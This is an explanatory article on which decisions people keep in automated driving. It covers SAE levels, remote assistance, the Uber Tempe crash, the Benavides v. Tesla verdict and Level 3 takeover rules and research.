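# Which decisions stay with people in automated driving

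## What is automated, and which decisions are left to people

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, in some or all conditions. Companies such as Waymo use these systems to carry passengers through city streets with nobody at the wheel. People still make many of the decisions involved. They choose where the cars may go and how much risk is tolerable, they answer questions the software cannot resolve, and they decide what happens after a crash. Lawmakers, engineers and researchers disagree about which of these decisions should stay with people, partly because people sometimes make them badly.

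### One driverless trip

People make the first decisions about a driverless taxi ride months before the passenger gets in. Engineers at the operating company decide on which streets, at what speeds and in what weather the system will drive. Managers decide whether the system is safe enough to release, and in places that require a permit, a regulator decides whether to grant one. On the day of the ride, a depot worker checks the car and decides whether it is fit to go out. The passenger decides when to travel and where.

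After that, no person steers. The ADS keeps the car in its lane, stops it at red lights and gives way to a cyclist. Halfway there, a double-parked delivery van blocks the car, and the only way past is across a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car stops and sends a request to an operations centre. A worker there looks at the camera images and decides that the car may go round the van. The ADS steers it past, and some minutes later the passenger gets out.

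If another car had hit the taxi on the way, staff would have had to decide whether the taxi should clear the lane or stay where it was, and whom to notify. If the cause had looked like a fault shared by the whole fleet, someone would also have had to decide whether the other cars could stay on the road.

These people made key decisions without touching a steering wheel. A key decision is a choice outside routine driving that determines whether, where or under which exception a vehicle proceeds, or what risk people accept.

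### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers, and many legislators, describe the automated part in the vocabulary of J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides it into six subtasks:

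- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures

Scheduling the trip and choosing the destination fall outside the definition.

The standard sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to who performs this task and who performs the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle. At Level 0 a person does everything. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both but recognises only some of the events on the road, so a driver has to watch throughout and step in. From Level 3 upward the system performs the entire task while it is on, and only systems at these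 levels count as ADSs. The person in a Level 3 car may look away, but has to take over when the system issues a request (a transition demand). A Level 4 system also performs the fallback, but only drives within set conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human could.

In September 2026 SAE International reworded its short descriptions of the levels of driving automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". This wording seems to allow human driving for other purposes, such as getting a stranded car home, but according to the document, the short descriptions are not the definitions.

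According to an earlier edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, which expresses what the designers intend the system and the person each to do. For example, a Level 3 user's assigned role is to be ready to take over, even if that user has fallen asleep. The label "Level 4" on its own is therefore not evidence that a car performs well without people. In an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, calls the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is". The scheme has drawn considerable criticism, which *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers along with its evolution.

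Up to Level 4, a system works only within its operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions engineers designed it for. One Level 4 system may park cars in a single garage while another carries passengers across a city. SAE International's 2016 edition therefore treats level and domain as independent, and an accurate description of a feature must include both. Even a Level 5 system would stop the vehicle and wait in conditions that no human driver could manage, such as a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

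When a Level 4 vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, or a component fails, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition from SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the car may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane. A Level 3 system may reach a minimal risk condition on some roads, but it cannot guarantee it. In Wendling's example of a bridge with no shoulder, the person in the seat may have to deal with the failure.

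"Minimal" is relative here. A car stopped in a traffic lane is probably safer than the same car driving on with a failed sensor, but it can still block an ambulance. The definition also leaves open when the car may set off again and who decides.

### Where in the driving a person decides

The dynamic driving task leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by driving. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three kinds of effort, which the 2016 edition from SAE International adopts:

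- **Strategic** effort is trip planning: whether, when and where to go, and by which route.
- **Tactical** effort is manoeuvring in traffic: when to overtake, which lane to use, how fast to go.
- **Operational** effort is the split-second, barely conscious correction of steering, brakes and accelerator.

The dynamic driving task consists of the tactical and operational parts of driving. Strategy is outside it at every level of automation, so even a perfect Level 5 car would need somebody to tell it where to go. The same edition avoids the word "autonomous" partly because an ADS follows its users' commands and does not govern itself.

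The decisions left to people are not only strategic. In the van example, a person decided whether to pass a stationary vehicle, which is a clearly tactical decision. People also decide whether a fleet is safe enough to release before any trip begins, and that decision has no obvious place in Michon's division.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, proposed that designers can automate four classes of functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree, so asking only whether a human is involved is usually too coarse.

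When the car reaches the van, its sensors collect information. The ADS analyses it and finds a stationary object with a gap beside it. The remote worker approves a way past. The ADS then carries out the manoeuvre, watching for oncoming traffic as it does so. Only the third of these four stages involves a person.

How much the worker contributes depends on the design. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which the engineering site PetroWiki reproduces in revised form, distinguishes a computer that acts if a human approves from one that acts unless a human disapproves. If the worker is inattentive, the car stays stopped under the first design but crosses the yellow line under the second.

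Designers can also put the person at the second stage, analysis. For example, the ADS might send a worker a factual question, such as whether the bus ahead is loading children. The ADS then uses the answer to select and carry out an action. The worker may not feel they have decided how the car moves, but a wrong "no" can send it past the bus while children are boarding.

A person can be involved at a stage without exercising judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation at international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The stakes at an operations centre are different, but the same concern applies to anyone who approves one request after another.

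### Remote assistance and remote driving

The 2021 edition of J3016 introduced a distinction between remote driving and remote assistance, which Wendling illustrated with a car blocked by a double-parked vehicle. In remote driving, a worker could use a joystick linked to the car's steering and brakes to drive it past the obstacle. Wendling concluded that a vehicle relying on this would be Level 3. In remote assistance, the worker would send instructions that the car follows by driving itself, which is compatible with Level 4. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021) points out that SAE does not regard remote driving as a kind of automated driving, because a human is driving from another place.

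Other bodies make a similar distinction between remote assistance and driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). The British standards body goes further and excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention (BSI, 2023), so a remote assistant should not be relied on for an emergency stop. According to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles state that a remote intervention operator shall not drive the vehicle.

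In practice, the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear. ISO's (2025) international standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes includes remote driving "under very limited conditions" among the support functions. In *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four types of remote operation: monitoring, management, assistance and driving.

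A proposal for United Nations guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes remote staff as supporting "tactical functions" while the ADS continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task. But J3016 counts tactical functions as part of that task, so it is unclear whether the ADS still performs all of it when a person picks the manoeuvre. BSI's wording suggests that it does, because the person supplies a revised goal and the ADS still works out every movement needed to reach it. This seems right for "go round the van", but less convincing when the instruction is a detailed path. The proposal describes the area as still developing.

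### The people with a role

A passenger in a Level 4 taxi has no duty to respond to anything, while the occupant of a Level 3 car has to stay ready to drive. A safety driver in a test vehicle watches the system and must intervene if it errs.

Remote staff often do more than answer requests from stuck cars. KPMG (2024) describes specialists who talk to passengers over the car's speakers after a collision, and remote assistants who tell firefighters or police how to approach the vehicle. The industry has begun to treat these workers' competence as a safety matter in its own right. The voluntary recommendations in AVSC (2026) cover baseline training topics, assessment, recurrent and remedial training, interface design, and operator well-being.

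The operating company is responsible for running the driverless fleet. According to the 2021 edition from SAE International, this may involve checking that vehicles are ready, putting them into service, authorising trips, managing emergencies, repairing the cars and acting as the responsible agent in dealings with police and other authorities. Engineers decide how the system behaves in situations they have foreseen, and which situations should trigger a request for help. Regulators decide what a company has to show before and during operation.

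Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct and indirect human control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human while it operates, for instance whether somebody can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which for weapons they trace to design and testing. A safety driver exercises direct control, while engineers and regulators mostly exercise indirect control. A car with no human driver can still be under considerable indirect control.

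### The key decisions, by when people make them

| When | Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | On which roads, at what speeds and in what weather may the system drive? | Engineers and the company, within limits set by a regulator |
| Before release | How much risk is acceptable, and compared with which human driver? | Regulator and company |
| During a trip | May the vehicle make an exception to a traffic rule? | Remote staff, or engineers in advance |
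| During a trip | What does an ambiguous scene mean? | Remote staff |
| During a trip | Should a person take over, and when? | Occupant at Level 3, safety driver in a test |
| After an event | May the vehicle move? | Remote staff, police or other responders |
| After an event | Whom must the company tell, and how much? | Company |
| After an event | Should the fleet stop or restrict service (a stand-down)? | Company or regulator |

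Decisions can move between these periods. For example, engineers could write a rule that lets the car pass a double-parked van whenever the oncoming lane is clear for a certain distance. Remote workers would then no longer decide each case, but someone would have chosen that distance in advance for the whole fleet. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. Here it replaces many small judgements, each of which could be wrong separately, with one judgement whose error would be repeated wherever the rule applies.

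### Four reasons to leave a decision to a person

**The system lacks the ability.** This explains most requests for remote assistance, which AVSC ties to circumstances that exceed the system's design capabilities. Better technology could remove the need, since an ADS that reliably recognised a loading school bus would not have to ask about it. An argument for human involvement that rests on ability alone is therefore temporary, though nobody can say in general when it will stop applying. Keeping people out might even be safer. The 2021 edition from SAE International notes that designers of Level 4 and 5 systems may bar users from performing the fallback to reduce crash risk.

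Some decisions stay with people because the law requires it. German law, for example, requires a technical supervisor who can approve manoeuvres that a driverless vehicle proposes. In the United States, Firlej and Taeihagh found that a 2018 federal policy document no longer assumed that automated vehicles need human control, while some states required it by law, for instance by mandating safety drivers. Such laws apply until legislators change them. Better technology can give legislators grounds to do so, but how quickly they act is a political matter.

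**Someone must be answerable.** After a serious crash, police, courts and injured people need a person or company that can explain what happened and bear the consequences. Software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Better technology does not remove this need, although good records make it easier to establish who did what. But a human does not have to approve each manoeuvre for someone to be answerable, because a company can answer for a decision that its software made. It would also be wrong to blame a worker who had only four seconds and a blurred image to decide whether to approve a manoeuvre.

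**How safe an automated car must be is a value judgement.** China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026. China has since issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, due to take effect in July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, these systems must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Regulators could have chosen the average driver instead, which is a lower bar because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They could also have required systems to be far safer than any human, and accepted that safer-than-average cars would stay off the road for longer. More data can show how often a system crashes, but people must still decide what crash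 rate is acceptable, however much sensors and software improve.

A decision may be left to a person for several reasons at once. When a car has just hit a pedestrian, for example, a person may currently have to judge whether anyone is underneath, because the sensors cannot detect that. Better sensors would remove that reason, but a police officer at the scene may still have the legal authority to decide whether the car moves, and the company will still be accountable if it does.

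## The safety driver in the fatal Uber test crash, Tempe 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

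### The last six seconds

The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Vasquez had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The ADS | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down at the console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
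| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
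| 1.2 | 43 | Returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts steering left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It could recognise pedestrians, but engineers had not programmed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It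 could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber called the one-second delay before braking "action suppression". During the delay, the ADS checked that the hazard was real and searched for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. No alert sounded at the start of the delay. When it ended, the ADS braked up to set limits (a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed) if braking within them could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the ADS sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The ADS therefore braked more gently when a collision had become unavoidable than when it could still prevent one, even though a slower impact might have saved a life. Before hitting Herzberg, the car slowed mostly because it was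 preparing to turn right at the next junction.

### What an attentive operator could have done

Four days after the crash, Tempe police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle on the same stretch of road at the same time of night. A second officer, driving the SUV at walking pace, could see her from 637 feet away. The dashcam footage makes the road look much darker than investigators found it to be.

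The car was still coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, so the NTSB did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen her that early. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. According to the investigators, an attentive driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time, but Vasquez looked up about a second too late to do so.

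The ADS also detected the emergency too late, 1.2 seconds before impact. By the same reckoning, the last moment for full braking had already passed. Even an operator watching the road could not have waited for the software to detect the danger. She would have had to see Herzberg herself, judge that the car was not going to react, and brake, all while the car continued to drive normally.

Earlier in the trip, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. Responding to a warning is the task of a Level 3 driver. In the crash, she needed to respond to a failure without a usable warning.

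### Decisions Uber had already made

Uber's engineers and managers had removed or weakened several protections before the crash, each time relying on the operator to compensate.

Uber suppressed hard braking to guard against false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there is itself dangerous. The concern was reasonable. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. But false alarms are a weaker reason for not braking hard when the system still predicted a collision after the extra second of checking.

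The Volvo SUV came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. This system switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

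Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler, and drivers were given both jobs, which allowed the company to run more cars. Drivers now had to look away from the road occasionally as part of the job. The driver in the Tempe crash also had no colleague beside her who might have spotted a hazard or objected to her phone use.

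Uber knew that people crossed these roads away from crosswalks. It trained operators with motorised dummies that did the same, and several operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's software was not designed to anticipate these crossings.

Vasquez had also made a decision in advance when she set up her phone before leaving the garage, although Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she was using the tablet just before the crash. The phone and tablet records contradict both statements. She had almost nothing left to decide by the last second, but Uber's managers had had months to reconsider their choices.

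### The probable cause and the prosecutions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: the company assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to pay too little attention to a system because it usually works. The investigators traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and although every car had a camera facing the operator, supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Two other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

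Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so its prosecutors passed the criminal case to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the letter gave no further reasons. Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The broadcaster KTNV reports that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

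The prosecutor's decision on Uber is hard to assess without the reasoning behind it. A company can run a poor safety programme without committing a crime, and watching television at the wheel is easier to prove than a failure spread across management. Still, the criminal courts punished only the safety driver, who had the least power over the car's design. The theory of meaningful human control addresses how far responsibility should extend to designers and managers.

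### Why watching a reliable system is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the rest. That usually includes watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. But people who rarely perform a task lose practice at it, and the failures they have to deal with are likely to be unusual.

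Watching is also difficult in itself. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on, and detection dropped markedly within the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

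Attention fading over the trip explains Vasquez's behaviour only in part. She was streaming the show before the car reached a public road, and her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash. Complacency is a better explanation, because she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is an inference about her state of mind, and deliberate rule-breaking is a simpler description of the same conduct. The two are compatible, since people may break a rule more readily when doing so has never had consequences. Other operators broke Uber's phone policy too, and the company caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018 even though it checked infrequently.

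The NTSB also cites evidence of automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and notes that people detect failures less often in systems that rarely fail. In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) found that more automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload while the system worked, but worsened their performance when it failed. This loss was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information, and an ADS selects actions continuously. The experiments mostly used simulated control tasks, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size on the road.

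A better ADS can make a car with a safety driver safer overall even if the driver misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose a system fails ten times over a given distance and its operator misses 40% of the failures, or four. If an improved version fails once over the same distance and the operator misses 80% of failures, the expected number missed falls to 0.8. It would still be a mistake to count on the operator catching failures at the old rate.

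### Driver monitoring and training

One could reply that Uber supervised its staff badly. The company had a camera pointed at Vasquez, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console. Anyone who watched a few minutes of the recording would have seen this. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

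A camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road would very probably have helped in Tempe, mainly by discouraging Vasquez from watching the show. It would have been less useful as a last-second alarm. Her final look down began 6 seconds before impact, so with a three-second threshold, for example, the chime would have sounded 3 seconds before impact. That would have left her about one second to find Herzberg in the dark and start braking in time. A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

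Drivers sometimes defeat monitoring, too. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which researchers interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The users said they could easily get round the check that their hands were on the wheel, and some knowingly did. This is evidence against a fairly crude check, and it doesn't show that cameras that track the eyes are as easy to defeat.

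Training also has limits. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of it and received a performance award, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash. Safety drivers do learn useful skills on the job. In another study that Mukherjee and colleagues discuss, 26 safety drivers described braking or steering before the system could make a mistake they had learned to expect. This prevents crashes, but it can also hide defects from the engineers, who may see a smooth trip when the driver had to intervene. Mukherjee and colleagues see the drivers as carrying legal and moral responsibility for systems they cannot fully understand or control. Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how well newer monitoring works.

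When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put safety monitors in the front passenger seat, where they could tell the car to stop but could not readily steer it. In an emergency like the one in Tempe, a monitor would have fewer options than Vasquez had, and there is no obvious reason why staying attentive would be easier from that seat. The arrangement is better suited to slower problems, such as a car that has stopped in a bad place.

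### Benavides v. Tesla

Ordinary customers monitor Level 2 cars without three weeks of training or a supervisor. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in one such car, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving it in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

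In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which left 67% with McGee, the inattentive driver. Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Unlike the prosecutors in the Tempe case, who had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, the jurors could divide responsibility between the driver and the company.

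Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The estate and Angulo responded in September 2026 that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, McGee was inattentive partly because of what Tesla had led him to believe.

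Several outside groups have sided with Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, noting that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But whether a company's conduct deserves punishment is a separate question from its share of the blame for a crash. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they want the court to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million on the figures above. That would lower what Tesla pays without changing the jury's division of fault. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

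## Handing control back to the driver on request: Level 3 systems

George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, was supposed to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 driver does not have to do so until the system issues a transition demand, and so avoids the difficulty of watching a machine that almost always works. However, the driver must resume driving within seconds of the demand, which is difficult for someone who has been reading.

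### Switching the system on and looking away

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for these cars and covers "automated lane keeping systems" for motorways. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Britain and Japan, but not the United States or China. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, which mostly restricted the systems to motorway traffic jams. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, provided that systems going faster than 60 km/h can change lanes while making an emergency stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the time limits described here.

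The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. It may become active only after a deliberate action by the driver, who must be in the seat, belted and available to drive. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Weather and road conditions must be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and the unit that records who was driving must be working. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system generally has to issue a transition demand immediately.

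National traffic law largely determines what the driver may do while the system is driving, but the regulation does cover the car's own screens. A film or an email on a built-in display must disappear as soon as a transition demand begins. This requirement does not apply to a phone in the driver's hand.

The driver may not sleep, because the car must keep checking that the driver is available. It looks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate movements of the head or body, or use of the controls. At least two of these signs must each have confirmed the driver's availability within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the system warns the driver at once and, if the driver does not react, issues a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning. Unbuckling the belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a demand.

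Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the system has confirmed that she is available. Thirty seconds could pass before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand, and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds, with the ADS driving all the way. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten the delay considerably.

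### The transition demand

Some transition demands are predictable, such as the one before the driver's motorway exit. The system has to issue these early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver did nothing. Others result from events that could not be predicted when the driver switched the system on, such as roadworks, heavy rain, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck. In these cases the system issues the demand when it detects the problem. It must also issue one immediately if it detects a fault that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

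| Time since the demand began | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensify the warning and include vibration, if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and slow down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second squared, until the car stops or the driver takes over |

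The regulation calls the process of bringing the car to a minimal risk condition a minimum risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the system may begin this manoeuvre without waiting 10 seconds. The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the lane it is already in. The system then switches off, and the car must not move again until the driver moves it. The driver cannot turn the system back on without restarting the car.

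Drivers can prevent all this by taking hold of the steering wheel, as long as the system confirms that they are attentive. They count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task.

### 361 metres at motorway speed

A car travels about 167 m in 10 seconds at 60 km/h and about 361 m at 130 km/h. If the driver does nothing in that time and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 m to stop from 60 km/h, or 163 m from 130 km/h. For a planned handover at 130 km/h, the takeover demand therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

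A driver may be reading the news on the centre screen at 130 km/h when the car approaches unexpected roadworks. The screen goes blank and a tone sounds. The car may travel 144 m before a vibration warning has to start. The driver has to look up, find out which lane the car is in and how fast it is going, and see what lies ahead. She also has to check for vehicles beside and behind before changing lanes. Then she has to decide whether to brake, merge, follow a worker's signals or carry on between the cones. A driver who had been steering all along would already know much of what she has to find out.

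The available distance can be shorter than 361 m because an unplanned demand comes only when the system detects the problem. If the sensors pick up a fallen load 200 m ahead, a car that keeps its speed will reach it in 5.5 seconds. A driver who uses the full 10 seconds will be too late, so the system cannot rely on the driver to prevent the crash.

The United Nations regulation assigns this task to the system. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. When a collision is imminent, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as the car can if necessary. It may delay handing over until the danger has passed, and may weaken or suppress the driver's input if that input would cause a collision. Uber, by contrast, had relied largely on its operator for emergency braking.

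### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver switches the automation off, typically by steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. They compared conditions within each study as well as results across studies. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, they report shorter mean times when:

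- the situation was more urgent
- the driver was not holding a device
- the driver was not doing another task that required looking at something
- the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment
- the request came as a sound or vibration, rather than only as a visual signal or not at all

They found no consistent effect of age.

The result for handheld devices shows a gap in the regulation, because a transition demand clears the car's own screen but the driver still has to put down a phone. Practice also helps, but a driver whose system rarely issues an unexpected demand will have had less of it when one comes. Bainbridge described this loss of skill.

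Takeover times are hard to interpret because they depend on urgency. If people take over faster when they have to, the slower times in calm situations partly reflect a choice not to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long drivers take to resume control when no danger is imminent. According to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a second task. The drivers took between 1.9 seconds (about 60 m of travel at that speed) and 25.7 seconds (about 800 m) to resume control. Those with a second task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

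The slowest of these takeovers took longer than the 10-second minimum in Regulation 157, so a car following those rules might already have been stopping. The participants had no reason to rush, so this does not show that 10 seconds is too short in an emergency. In Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier research, the median takeover time in urgent situations was 2.5 seconds, though some drivers took up to 15.

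They argue that designers should consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. The meta-analysis supports this, because conditions with a longer mean time also had a wider spread. Whatever slows the average driver therefore probably slows the slowest drivers by more. The data from the 129 studies are mostly averages, which don't show how long the slowest drivers took. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their lecture slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual times could have been much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

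### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Martens and Zhang also caution that the meta-analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is alongside.

In *Coming back into the loop*, Louw, Merat and colleagues (2017) tested 75 drivers in a simulator. While the automation was driving, the researchers hid varying amounts of the road scene and of the information about the system's status. The drivers then had to resume control in a critical traffic event. Those who had seen less took over more slowly, but they did not start to avoid the collision any later.

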